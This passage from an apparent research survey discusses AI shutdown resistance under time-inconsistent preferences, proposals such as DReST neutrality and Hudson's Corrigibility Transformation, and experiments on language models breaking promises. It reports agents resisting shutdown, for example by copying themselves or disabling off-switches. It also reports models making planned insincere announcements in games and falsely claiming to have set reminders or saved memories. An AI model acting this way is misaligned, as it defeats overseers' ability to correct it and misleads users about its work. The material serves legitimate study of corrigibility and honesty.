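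A sophisticated agent with the same discount function would foresee the reversal and accept a loss of up to 2 at step 0 to guarantee resistance later. For example, it could copy itself to another server, or hand the job to a program that will resist on its behalf. At step 1 it would regret this and prefer to shut down, but it could no longer undo the arrangement. A resolute agent wouldn't need such an arrangement, because it would carry out the plan it made at step 0.

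An operator who tests an agent only by sending a stop request could therefore get a misleading result. In an environment where the sophisticated agent cannot commit to anything in advance, it complies every time. The test would also have to give it a chance to prepare some time before the request.

The same discount function can turn a cooperative agent into one that resists. Suppose the agent gains 16 at step 1 if it ignores the stop request, because it finishes its current task, and 30 at step 2 if it complies, because its operators restart it on a better task. This is the 16-or-30 choice again, so at step 0 the agent plans to comply, but at step 1 it prefers to ignore the request, because the 30 is discounted to 15.

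If the operators ask a naive agent at step 0 whether it will stop, it will say yes and mean it. A sophisticated agent will predict that it will ignore the request, and it would give up as much as 2 units of reward for its operators to have a switch it cannot override. Patience makes the agent safer in this case, since an exponential agent complies if its γ is high enough.

In both examples, the agent's preference reverses when the amount at stake in step 1 is between 15 and 20. A penalty just above 15 is therefore enough to deter the agent from resisting when the time comes. But at step 0, when it could still buy a lock, the agent will want to resist unless the penalty is above 20.

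Present bias therefore makes an agent less likely to resist when resistance takes effort now for a later benefit, but more likely to resist when resistance lets it finish something now. An agent can resist for the second reason without caring about the distant future. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment in which some language models resisted shutdown within a single short task, so a short horizon alone does not ensure compliance.

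### Correction as a planned change of preferences

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online essay, describes a shutdown button as a switch between two goals. The agent should follow an "on-goal" until someone presses the button and an "off-goal" afterwards. This switch creates the same conflict as the preference reversals discussed so far, although a signal causes it rather than the passage of time. Before anyone presses the button, the agent can foresee that its later self will work against its present goal, so it has a motive to prevent the change.

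People may also want to give an agent a different goal without shutting it down. *Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) lists three reasons: they specified the goal badly, the agent learned the wrong lesson from its training examples, or they have changed their minds. Hudson treats shutdown as the special case in which the new goal is to shut down at once.

An early proposal, utility indifference, compensates the agent for shutting down. Stuart Armstrong suggested it in 2010, and Nate Soares and colleagues examined it in the 2015 paper that introduced the term "corrigible". If the agent expects 30 units of utility from carrying on, it also gets 30 for shutting down. If the expected utility of carrying on rises to 40, the compensation rises to 40 too. The agent then gains nothing by preventing or causing a press of the shutdown button.

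However, an agent that is indifferent to the button has no reason to maintain it. If the button breaks and repairing it would lower the agent's utility by 1, the agent leaves it broken, because a working button is worth no more to it than a broken one. For the same reason, it has no reason to put a button on any new agent it builds. Another problem, which Hudson describes, is that the compensation depends on what the agent believes it would have achieved, so an agent that is about to shut down gains by convincing itself that it was close to a great success.

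Compensation is also harder to set for an agent with time-inconsistent preferences. Take the agent that discounts by 1/(1+t) and would gain 30 at step 2 if it did not shut down at step 1. From step 0, the 30 is worth 10 and compensation at step 1 counts half, so the agent is indifferent if the compensation is 20. From step 1, the 30 is worth 15, so the agent is indifferent if the compensation is 15. If the developers set it at 20, the agent will prefer shutdown by 5 at step 1 and have a motive to press its own button. If they set it at 15, the agent will value shutdown at only 7.5 from step 0, and it would give up as much as 2.5 to disable the button in advance. No single amount makes this agent indifferent at both steps, whereas 27 does so for an exponential agent with γ = 0.9.

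### Agents that do not compare long histories with short ones

Thornley's three theorems all assume that the agent's preferences meet certain conditions, so a developer can try to build an agent that violates one of them. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) drops the completeness condition. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is the agent's whole history up to shutdown. Such an agent prefers making five paperclips to making four if both trajectories end at the same step. If they end at different steps, it has no preference and chooses at random. An indifferent agent would start to prefer one trajectory if it gained an extra paperclip, but a POST agent would still have no preference.

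An agent that chose at random between resisting shutdown and allowing it would not be safe. Thornley answers this objection by arguing that a competent agent is never certain how long it will run. Whatever it does, it gives every possible length of run some probability, so resisting shutdown only makes some lengths more likely and others less. An agent with no preference between lengths should not give up anything it values to change those probabilities.

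Thornley compares this to an ice cream shop where a wheel decides which flavour a customer gets. A customer with no preference between the flavours will not bribe the server to bias the wheel. An agent has the corresponding property, which Thornley calls neutrality, if it never gives up anything just to shift probability from one length to another. In the following example, the agent cares only about paperclips and gives up one at the first step if it resists.

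| | Allow shutdown | Resist shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Paperclips if it runs for one step | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if it runs for two steps | 3 | 2 |
| Chance that it runs for two steps | 10% | 90% |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An ordinary agent resists shutdown because it expects 1.8 paperclips from resisting and only 1.2 from allowing it. A neutral agent compares the two options separately for each length of time it might run. It gets one more paperclip by allowing shutdown whether it runs for one step or two, so it allows shutdown.

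Thornley describes several situations in which neutrality gives no such protection. An agent might build its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. This would block the button by accident, and putting several buttons in different places would solve the problem. An agent might also treat surviving a shutdown attempt as evidence of its own power, and so expect to make ten paperclips in the second step instead of two. Resisting would then leave it better off if it ran for two steps and worse off if it ran for one, so neutrality would not settle the choice. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because surviving with hardly any effort would be even stronger evidence of power.

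Neutrality also leaves open whether the agent will make investments. Suppose it can add $1 to a user's account now, or $3 at the next step if it is still running. The first option is better if the agent runs for one step, and the second is better if it runs for two. Thornley therefore adds a stronger condition, under which the agent adds up an option's values at every possible run length, ignoring how likely each length is, and picks the option with the highest total. The $1 counts at both lengths, for a total of $2, and the $3 counts at one, for a total of $3, so the agent invests.

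In a simple case, this rule amounts to weighting rewards by date. If the agent might run for one, two or three steps and it values a history by its total reward, a reward at step 1 counts three times, one at step 2 twice and one at step 3 once. At step 2, the one-step history is no longer possible, but the weights on steps 2 and 3 are still 2 and 1, so the agent is consistent by Lattimore and Hutter's theorem. It accepts shutdown and keeps its plans, so a developer can get corrigible behaviour without inconsistency. If the agent always considered the next three possible lengths instead, those weights would change to 3 and 2, and its preferences could reverse, as with any moving horizon.

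Hudson objects that very unlikely lengths can dominate the agent's choices. Suppose the agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of stopping after one step, and can earn either 10 now or 19 at the next step. The 10 counts once for each length, for a total of 20, so the agent takes it, although waiting would earn almost 19 on average. Thornley's method lets developers choose how heavily each length counts, which could reduce this loss, but they would have to choose in training, before they knew the odds in a particular task.

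### Training agents to be neutral

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduces a reward function for producing such agents and tests it on very simple ones. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applies the same reward function to neural networks and language models.

In Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), the agent does the same task many times and chooses each time how long to run. Its reward is based on its score as a share of the best possible score for the length it chose. The discount is for repetition rather than delay, so the reward shrinks if the agent has already chosen that length often. The agent therefore does best by dividing its choices evenly between the lengths and scoring as high as it can in each.

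In the gridworld tests, an agent moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to delay its shutdown. The researchers trained agents with two standard learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, and tested them on grids they had not seen in training. A neutrality of 1 means the agent chose shorter and longer runs equally often, and 0 means it always chose the same length. Usefulness is the average share of the best possible score that the agent earned for the length it chose.

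| Algorithm and reward | Neutrality | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.000 | 0.667 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.747 | 0.742 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.000 | 0.635 |
| A2C, DReST | 0.769 | 0.742 |

Cullen and colleagues had not expected the DReST agents to be more useful. The ordinary agents did better on the training grids, so they suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting to those grids.

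A revised version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, published in October 2026, reports new results for language models, after the team found that the order of the options had partly caused the earlier ones. They trained four models on 2,048 prompts, most of which asked the model to choose a shutdown time and the quality of its work. The trained models varied the shutdown time and almost always chose the better work.

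The researchers then tested the models on a kind of question that was not in their training. In one example, a model is summarizing a legal case. It has a 35% chance of running for the longer of two periods, and it can raise this to 75% by spending time on a script. The summary would then score two points less, whichever period the model got. Writing the script raises the expected score from 5.10 to 5.50, so an ordinary agent should write it, but a neutral one should not. The table shows how often models gave up points for a better chance of running longer, both in the main test and in a follow-up where doing so raised the expected score only slightly.

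| Model | Main test, ordinary training | Main test, DReST | Small gain, ordinary training | Small gain, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87.0% | 67.7% | 70.9% | 44.6% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 73.4% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86.1% | 66.2% | 75.7% | 48.3% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94.4% | 75.4% | 92.9% | 71.2% |

DReST made all four models less willing to give something up to delay shutdown, but in the main test each still did so at least about two-thirds of the time. Added randomness does not fully explain the drop, because randomness pushes choices towards 50% and two of the models fell below that in the follow-up test. The DReST models still influenced their shutdown time in at least 95% of answers when doing so improved the score at one length without lowering it at the other, as a neutral agent should.

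These were one-off questions about imaginary tasks. The researchers did not ask a model for its plan and then offer it the same choice later, so the results do not show whether a neutral answer would change as the shutdown approached.

### The Corrigibility Transformation

Hudson's proposal is to rewrite an agent's goal so that it chooses as if it could refuse correction, and then accepts correction anyway. The rewriting has four parts:

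1. Developers give the agent a free way to reject any change to its goal.
2. For each action, the agent estimates how much value it would achieve under its original goal if it took that action and rejected the change. The estimate includes all later rewards.
3. The agent receives this estimate as an immediate reward, whether or not it rejects the change. It gives no weight to later steps.
4. The agent receives a small bonus for accepting the change.

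Suppose an action is worth 10 to the agent if nobody interferes, but the operators intend to stop it. Unplugging the off-switch first would subtract 2 from that value, and the agent gets a bonus of 1 if it accepts being stopped.

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Act, and reject correction | 10 | 10 |
| Act, and accept correction | 0 | 11 |
| Unplug the switch, and reject correction | 8 | 8 |
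| Unplug the switch, and accept correction | 8 | 9 |

The agent acts under both goals, but it rejects correction under the original goal and accepts it under the transformed one. With the transformed goal, it has no reason to unplug the switch, because it already assumes in its estimates that it can reject correction without penalty.

The transformed agent is one-step myopic, like an agent trained with MONA, but its immediate reward comes from its own forecast instead of an overseer's approval. It can follow a long plan because the forecast covers later rewards, but it would give up no reward to keep its goal beyond the present step. Hudson proves that it does as well as the original agent until a correction arrives, if the rest of the world treats the two agents alike. The proof assumes that the original goal discounts exponentially. If the forecast instead weighted rewards by 1/(1+t), with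 t counted from each new step, the agent would accept correction but might drop its plans between corrections.

The construction also avoids the self-deception problem that utility indifference has. The agent can receive its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so any effect the action has on its beliefs comes too late to raise the reward.

Hudson tested the method in two gridworlds. In the first, an agent had to cross two tiles to reach a goal, and each tile had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down. One tile represented a proper shutdown and the other an improper one. The agent could disable either tile by pressing a button, but was supposed to disable only the improper one. The table shows how often agents accepted a proper shutdown when both tiles were active at the start, over 64 training runs for each method.

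| Method | Accepted proper shutdown |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 6% |
| Large reward for accepting | 9% |
| No ability to reject | 0% |
| Corrigibility Transformation | 89% |

Since the tile worked only 90% of the time, 89% is close to the maximum. Many of the agents that could not reject a shutdown learned to press a disabling button, which shows why Hudson gives the agent a way to refuse without penalty.

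In the second gridworld, an agent collected fruit. Picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered a correction, after which the agent would collect only ripe fruit. Where fruit was plentiful, agents with the transformed goal accepted a correction in 98% of runs, compared with 5% for agents with ordinary training. A large reward for accepting corrections worked almost as well here (96%), so this test is weaker evidence that the full construction is necessary.

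The transformation covers more than the same-length proposal does, since it applies to changes of goal as well as shutdown. But developers have to give the agent a working way to refuse correction and trust it not to use it. They also have to ensure that disrupting the correction signal always leaves the agent worse off, because the transformed goal does not discourage interference that does it no harm. There is also less evidence for the method, which Hudson has tested only on small gridworlds.

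Both proposals have difficulty with agents that create new agents. Thornley notes that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and argues that making a capable, non-neutral copy would take a training process that people could notice. Hudson extends the transformation by letting an agent refuse corrections on behalf of any agents it creates, so it gains nothing by making them incorrigible. This version requires developers to list the actions that create incorrigible agents, which they may not be able to do.

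### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad doubts that these theorems show what people often use them to show. He argues that existing results need substantial further assumptions to support the claim that it is hard to build a competent agent that would stop when asked in a situation where carrying on would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster.

His main objection to Thornley's first theorem is that it describes what an agent prefers before anyone has asked it to stop. His dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request gives an agent new information. Suppose an agent expects to gain 30 by carrying on, and an urgent request to stop convinces it that there is a 5% chance of a disaster worth −1,000. Carrying on is now worth 0.95 × 30 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −21.5, so the agent prefers to shut down. The agent may also care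 about respecting the request itself. The agent in the earlier example, which ignores a stop request to gain 16 at once, values the alternative at 15, so even a slight dislike of disobeying would change its choice.

An agent that resisted in such a situation would have to be badly confused about what people want, or care very little about it. Thorstad accepts that developers may fail to build agents that always do what people want, but he thinks this is far from building one that would cause a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

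Thorstad has a different objection to Krakovna and Kramar's result. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that fits its training, so it learns nothing from training about unfamiliar situations. Thorstad answers that a model that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. Similarly, an agent could learn from familiar shutdown requests how to treat a new one.

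*The shutdown problem* gives a partial reply. Developers can penalise every way they think of to interfere with a shutdown button, but the agent may learn to avoid only those methods. Its reluctance to interfere might also be too weak when it has much more to gain than it did in training. These risks are a good reason to want a safeguard that works even if the agent's values are wrong, and Thornley presents the same-length proposal as such a safeguard. But they do not show how likely an agent is to resist shutdown. The theorems do not show this either, because they take an agent's preferences as given and do not predict which preferences training will produce.

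Thorstad also argues that the same-length proposal reduces performance too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short run, or press a button to extend the run and collect two. An ordinary agent always presses the button, while a fully neutral agent presses it half the time and collects 1.5 coins on average. If the longer run offered 100 coins, the neutral agent would still press the button half the time and collect 50.5 on average. Thorstad compares its reasoning to that of someone who evades taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be richer if they don't pay. This reasoning ignores that paying makes jail less likely.

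Thornley answers a similar charge with an example from the philosopher James Joyce. A stranger offers to protect a parked car for $10. Whether the windscreen ends up intact or smashed, the owner would rather have kept the $10, but should still pay because paying makes an intact windscreen more likely. This matters to the owner, who prefers paying $10 and having an intact windscreen to keeping the $10 and having a smashed one. A same-length agent has no such preference between a long history and a short one, so it makes no mistake by its own standards.

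This means the agent is not irrational, but it does not help a user who wants the 100 coins. Thornley expects the random choices to disappear outside simple tests, because real agents will face probabilities of shutdown and will be unable to pick a length with certainty. Some loss would remain. In the paperclip example, the neutral agent expects 1.2 paperclips and the agent that resists expects 1.8, and giving up that difference makes the neutral agent safe to switch off. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness omits this loss, because it compares each run only with the best run of the same length. They plan to measure how well neutral agents perform overall.

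## Why do AI agents break promises?

In one of the previous section's examples, an agent told its operators that it would stop when asked and meant it, but carried on when the time came because a quick reward looked better. The agent broke its promise because its preferences had reversed. Agents also break promises for reasons unrelated to time-inconsistent preferences, and someone who sees only the broken promise can't tell which reason applies. Suppose an AI assistant tells a user on Monday that it will send a report on Tuesday, and the report never arrives.

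| Cause | What happened | What a researcher could check |
|---|---|---|
| Insincerity | The assistant never planned to send the report | Its private plan on Monday |
| Preference reversal | It planned to send the report, but on Tuesday a quicker reward looked better | Whether it changes its mind only as the date gets close |
| New information | It learned on Tuesday that the figures were wrong | Whether it knew anything on Tuesday that it didn't know on Monday |
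| Forgetting | It lost track of the promise | Whether a reminder solves the problem |
| Impossibility | It had no means of sending anything | Its tools on Monday |

The first two causes can be hard to separate. A reversal of preferences breaks a sincere promise only if the agent is naive, meaning it failed to foresee the reversal. A sophisticated agent foresees it, so it can only decline to promise or promise insincerely.

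### Breaking promises with stable preferences

An agent whose preferences never change can still break promises. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the best-known example in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. A traveller's car breaks down in the desert, and the only other driver around offers a lift in return for a reward. The traveller can pay only after reaching home, and is such a bad liar that the driver can tell whether a promise to pay is sincere. Suppose the rescue is worth 1,000 to the traveller and the reward costs 100.

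| Outcome | Value to the traveller |
|---|---|
| Gets home and doesn't pay | 1,000 |
| Gets home and pays | 900 |
| Stays in the desert | 0 |

The traveller ranks these outcomes the same way in the desert and at home. In the desert, the best plan is to pay after getting home, because the driver will rescue only someone who is going to pay. At home, the rescue is over and paying just costs 100. A traveller who always takes the best remaining option would not pay, so the driver, who can see this, drives on.

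The traveller doesn't discount, so impatience isn't the cause. Lattimore and Hutter proved that such an agent never abandons its best plan, but their theorem doesn't apply here because it assumes that the environment responds only to what the agent has done, and the driver responds to a prediction of what the traveller will do later.

A traveller who would pay can still do better when the driver is an imperfect judge of character. If the driver judges either type of traveller correctly with probability p, one who would pay can expect 900p and one who wouldn't can expect 1,000(1 − p). The first amount is larger when p is above about 0.53. In a 2024 article on imperfect detection in Kavka's toxin puzzle, Wapner cites estimates that lie detectors are right 70% to 80% of the time. At 75%, the traveller who would pay can expect 675 and the one who wouldn't can expect 250.

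The toxin puzzle also involves stable preferences. The person offered a million dollars for intending to drink the toxin would rather have the money without the illness, both before and after midnight. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, explains that people cannot form intentions at will, because an intention rests on reasons for the act itself. The money gives the person a reason to intend to drink, but they expect to have no reason to drink, so the intention won't form. The billionaire's contract forbids the obvious solutions that would work by supplying such a reason, such as signing away all their money to a political party they hate if they don't drink.

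The toxin puzzle shows that an agent may be unable to promise sincerely even when it would profit from doing so and doesn't want to deceive anyone. The traveller has the same difficulty, unless they care about repaying a person who helped them. In that case they have a reason to pay the driver, and can promise sincerely. Caring about repayment doesn't help with the toxin, because the billionaire gains nothing if the person drinks it.

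### Inconsistent plans and inconsistent preferences

Governments have the traveller's problem too. *Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977) gives the example of a plain that floods. It is best if nobody builds there, but if people do build, the government would rather pay for flood defences than let the houses flood. In invented numbers, the houses are worth 2 to the residents, defences cost the public 5, and a flood without defences would cost the residents 8.

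| Outcome | Value to residents | Value to society |
|---|---|---|
| No houses | 0 | 0 |
| Houses with defences | 2 | −3 |
| Houses without defences | −6 | −6 |

The government's best plan is to announce that it will never build defences. If people believe this, they don't build houses, and society gets 0. But once houses exist, defences improve the outcome from −6 to −3, so the government will build them. People foresee this and build houses, so the government breaks its word and society ends up with −3.

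The government ranks the three outcomes in the same order throughout, and it takes the whole future into account. Kydland and Prescott stress that the bad result is "not due to myopia". Standard planning methods treat the world as reacting only to past and present decisions, but people also react to the decisions they expect. The problem can also occur without a conflict of interest like the one between the residents and the government in this example. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, points out that it arises even in a society of identical households.

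Kydland and Prescott contrast this with a problem studied by the economist Robert Pollak, in which successive generations have different preferences. Like those generations, the successive selves of the hyperbolic agent in the 16-or-30 choice have inconsistent preferences. The traveller and the government, however, keep the same ranking of complete outcomes. Their plans are inconsistent because the plan that was best at the start stops being best once other people have acted on it. Economists usually mean this second kind of inconsistency when they call a policy time-inconsistent.

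The distinction affects what a developer can do about broken promises. Training an agent to discount exponentially would stop it from taking the 16, but would not make it pay the driver. A resolute agent would keep its promise in both cases. Outside constraints also work in both cases. Kydland and Prescott mention a law against building on the plain, and an enforceable contract would similarly bind the traveller.

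### Promises that researchers assigned to models

Experiments on promise-keeping in language models mostly use games with several players. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (April 2026), Shi, Zhang and colleagues tested nine models on six games, in groups of three to five players. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, for example, a player who volunteers gets 0, while a player who doesn't gets 1 if somebody else volunteers and −5 if nobody does. The prompt gave the rules and an announcement for each player, including the model. The model then chose its real action, with no penalty for departing from its announcement.

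On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

The researchers chose these announcements and told each model that it had "publicly announced" the action, so that every model would face the same opportunities. The 56.6% is therefore not a rate of broken promises in the ordinary sense. The models never made the promises themselves, so they could not have made them insincerely and had no earlier preference to reverse. The prompt also told each model to maximise its own outcome.

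Some of the assigned announcements were bad choices from the start. In the Weakest Link game, each player chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and gets three times the lowest effort in the group minus twice their own. If the model has announced 5 and everyone else has announced 1, choosing 5 earns it 3 − 10 = −7. Switching to 1 earns it 3 − 2 = 1 without lowering the other players' payoffs. Shi and colleagues separated harmless cases like this from harmful ones by counting how often models deviated in a particular way when the game allowed it.

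| Effect of the deviation, if the others kept their word | Share of opportunities taken |
|---|---|
| Helps the model without harming the group | 72.9% |
| Helps the model and harms the group | 38.4% |
| Helps the group but not the model | 27.7% |
| Helps neither | 19.3% |

The models were about half as willing to profit at the group's expense as to profit harmlessly. Shi and colleagues had GPT-5.1 read the reasoning behind 20,428 deviations. For most of the models, the majority of these explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise. The researchers interpret this as unreflective maximising. We would also expect it if a model did not regard a line in its prompt as its own promise.

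One argument is that a model that breaks promises assigned to it would probably break its own too. That is possible, but a model that wrote its own promises might avoid committing to actions that conflict with its preferences.

### Promises that models made themselves

A second experiment, published in July 2026, let the models make their own announcements. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play the same six games for ten rounds. They used GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, in groups of one model and in mixed groups, for a total of about 126,000 agent-rounds. Each round had three stages:

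1. Each agent privately wrote down which action it planned to take, what it would announce, and how it would react to the others' announcements.
2. The agents announced their actions in turn, and each could see the announcements before its own.
3. Each agent saw all the announcements and chose its real action.

If an agent didn't take the action it had announced, the researchers could look at its private plan. They counted the deviation as planned if the agent had already written there that it would announce one action and take another.

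When all the agents in a group used the same model, they deviated from what they had announced about 49% of the time on average, and they had planned about four-fifths of these deviations. The table shows some of the 18 combinations of model and game. In El Farol, players choose whether to go to a bar that is enjoyable only if fewer than half of them go. In the Diner's Dilemma, they split a restaurant bill equally, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish, but all do better if everyone orders the cheap one. In the Tragedy of the Commons, they share a lake whose fish run out if the total catch is too high.

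| Model and game | Broke its announcement | Share of deviations planned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, El Farol | 98.6% | over 99% |
| Llama, Diner's Dilemma | 98.4% | over 99% |
| GPT-5.2, Diner's Dilemma | 96.7% | over 99% |
| Claude, Volunteer's Dilemma | 61.9% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2, El Farol | 49.3% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2, Volunteer's Dilemma | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| Llama, Tragedy of the Commons | 10.1% | 28% |
| Claude, Weakest Link | 0% | none to plan |

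Where models broke their word most often, they had nearly always planned to, according to their private plans. Their announcements were insincere, so a preference reversal cannot explain the broken promises. This conclusion depends on the plans, which the models wrote and which may not show how they reached their decisions.

Insincere announcements weren't always selfish. GPT-5.2 agents told the other diners they would order the cheap dish, then ordered the expensive one. Llama agents said they would order the expensive dish, but nearly all of them ordered the cheap one. As a result, Llama agents each earned an average of 2.99 a round, close to the 3.00 they would have earned with full cooperation, while GPT-5.2 agents earned 2.00.

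Agents could also become honest without becoming more cooperative. In mixed groups of Claude and GPT-5.2, about 90% of agents began by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one. By the fourth round, every agent announced and ordered the expensive dish. Their ratings of one another's trustworthiness rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but they still earned 2.00 a round. Llama behaved as if other models' announcements were binding, which lowered its earnings in mixed groups. A single Llama agent that announced first among four Claude agents earned 0.02 a round, while the others each earned 2.62.

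Shi and colleagues describe GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma as the exception, because the agents had planned only 4.5% of their deviations. Unplanned deviations also outnumbered planned ones in three other combinations of model and game in the table. Unplanned deviations look more like changes of mind, but they are poor evidence of preference reversals.

The agents learned something between planning and acting. Suppose an agent plans to volunteer, announces it, and then sees two other agents announce that they will volunteer too. If it believes them, it now expects a payoff of 1 for staying out and 0 for volunteering. Its preferences are the same, but it has more information. It may have foreseen this, because the planning prompt asked how it would react to the others. An agent that wrote "I'll volunteer unless somebody else does" and then stayed out has carried out its plan, but this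 is counted as an unplanned deviation when only the single planned action is compared with the action taken.

Discounting is also an unlikely explanation because all the payoffs in a round arrive together. A discount function multiplies them all by the same weight, so approaching the end of the round cannot change their ranking. Forgetting is unlikely too, since the prompt for the final choice repeated the agent's plan and announcement.

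### Promises that an agent could never keep

A chatbot that says "I'll remind you tomorrow" will do nothing tomorrow if it runs only when the user writes to it. *Empty Commitments* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) calls this an empty commitment, a promise of later action that nothing in the agent's tools or software can carry out. An observer can detect one as soon as the agent makes it, because whether the agent can keep the promise depends on how its developers set it up.

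The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They tested four open-weight models (8 to 14 billion parameters) with different sets of tools. They counted a response as a failure if the model made an empty commitment, claimed to have done something it hadn't, or promised something feasible without making the tool call needed to do it.

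With no tools and no information about when they would run again, the models made empty commitments in 37.2% of responses and false claims, such as "Done! I've set a reminder", in another 8.7%. A scheduling tool reduced the combined failure rate from 45.9% to 14.8%. Models with a scheduler still broke some promises they could have kept. When they promised something that required a tool call, they failed to make the call 7.6% of the time, excluding replies that mainly asked the user for details.

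The 45.9% failure rate depends partly on the choice of requests, because the researchers wrote about half of them from templates. On requests taken from a collection of real voice-assistant commands, the rate was 26.2%. The automatic checker also flagged too many responses, but excluding every flagged response that human annotators would have excused still leaves the 45.9% figure at 31.5% or higher.

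A much stronger model, GPT-6.1 Sol, failed in only 4.4% of responses without tools, because it usually told the user that it couldn't do what they asked. It also judged all the responses, including its own, so this figure is less certain.

Tang and colleagues then tried three remedies on the smaller models. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Remedy | Failures, no tools | Failures, with scheduler | Needless refusals, with scheduler |
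|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the model when it runs and what it remembers | −20.9 | −0.1 | +1.9 |
| Also tell it to use a tool or say no | −40.6 | −4.4 | +8.8 |
| Check each reply and have the model rewrite failures | −42.5 | −12.5 | +0.8 |

All three remedies work mainly by getting the models to make fewer promises. None made the models reliably call the scheduler when they had one, so users got fewer false assurances but not many more reminders.

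### Dropped promises and promises kept too long

*Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2026), by a team with several of the same members, examines promises that an agent could keep. An assistant serves a team in a shared chat channel. For example, Alice asks it to book a room once an agenda is final, and it promises to. Other messages follow, and in most versions someone cancels the request. Then a message announces that the agenda is final. The researchers varied who cancelled, how they worded it and how long the assistant had to wait, across eight kinds of task. They inserted the promise in the same words each time, so, as in the April experiment with games, the assistant did not write its own.

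Under their rule, only Alice, or someone authorised by her or by company policy, can release the assistant from its promise to her. An assistant can then go wrong by dropping the promise when someone without that authority tells it to, or by booking the room after Alice has cancelled. The table shows the results when the assistant had no written policy on who could cancel.

| Model | Dropped it though nobody cancelled | Did it after the requester cancelled | Dropped it on someone else's word |
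|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 8% | 69% | 18% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 8% | 39% | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 39% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36% | 8% | 58% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 31% | 0% | 64% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 0% | 28% |

The first column of results is a baseline for forgetting, but its rates are too high because one task was to post an announcement whose text Alice never supplied, and some models reasonably asked for the text instead. Without that task, GPT-6.1 Sol never dropped a promise that nobody had cancelled, while Llama still dropped 57%. Llama dropped promises about as often when nobody had cancelled them as when the wrong person had, so it seems to have mostly forgotten them.

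In a less obvious kind of forgetting, the smallest Qwen model kept track of the promise but forgot Alice's cancellation. It replied to the cancellation with a message such as "Understood. I won't book Maple for Friday", and then booked the room a few turns later.

The larger models remembered the cancellation but too readily accepted that it released them from their promise. When a colleague of equal rank told the assistant directly not to bother, Qwen3.8-27B dropped its promise to Alice 89% of the time and GPT-6.1 Sol 83%, mostly without asking her. A one-paragraph policy on who may cancel fixed most of this for the larger models, but did little to stop the smaller ones from acting on requests that Alice had cancelled.

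Wei and colleagues also compared a wait of one message with a wait of twenty. When nobody had cancelled, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise 22% of the time after the short wait and 39% after the long one. GPT-6 Luna dropped it less often after the long wait (28%) than after the short one (44%). This is close to a test of delay alone, but a longer wait also meant more text to read, which could cause forgetting. The comparison also can't show a preference reversal, because that requires a competing reward that looks better as it gets closer, and the assistant had nothing to gain by breaking its promise.

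### When the next session inherits a promise

A language model does not by itself remember earlier sessions. In a new session, it can read only what its software gives it, such as the old conversation, a summary or a saved note. If that material doesn't mention an earlier promise, the model can keep it only by chance, even if the promise was sincere.

An agent may break a promise because the earlier run that made it never saved it. With no tools available, the models in *Empty Commitments* failed on 82% of requests to remember something for next time, usually by agreeing to remember it. Giving them a memory tool helped, but 10.4% of all their responses with that tool still claimed to have saved something without making a call to save it. The user then expects the assistant to remember, but the next session starts with no record of the request.

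An agent can save a promise and still fail to keep it. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a system that stores an agent's intentions across interactions. The system separately records whether an intention is still pending, whether the time has come to act on it, and whether the agent has acted, because none of these guarantees the next. Liu and Gabriel's *PM-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents carry out delayed intentions at the right moment during a simulated week of other activity. The agents' main difficulty was judging when to act, and simple forgetting did not explain their failures.

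The contents of the record matter too. After every message, Wei and colleagues reminded some of their models of the open promise and the person they had made it to. This made the models less likely to drop the promise on a colleague's word, but Gemma became more likely to act on the promise after a valid cancellation (74% of the time, up from 53%), because the reminder still showed it as open. Adding a line that recorded the cancellation lowered this to 32%.

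Five models also tried keeping the list themselves, and four of them then almost never acted on a cancelled promise. But without a policy on who may cancel, they recorded many invalid cancellations as valid and followed their own notes. GPT-6 Luna behaved correctly in 49% of runs with the policy alone, and in 83% with both the policy and the list.

Even if the new session finds an accurate note that says, "You promised Alice you would book the room," it might treat this as its own promise, as an instruction, or as an irrelevant fact about an earlier program. Researchers have not yet tested this directly, but two of the experiments above created a similar situation by attributing to each model a promise it had not written. In the chat channel, where breaking the promise brought no benefit, most models usually kept it if nobody cancelled. In the April games, where breaking it was often beneficial,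 models did so more than half the time. The tasks differ in too many ways for a strict comparison, but the results suggest that models may keep an inherited promise when they have no reason to break it, yet often abandon it for a competing reward.
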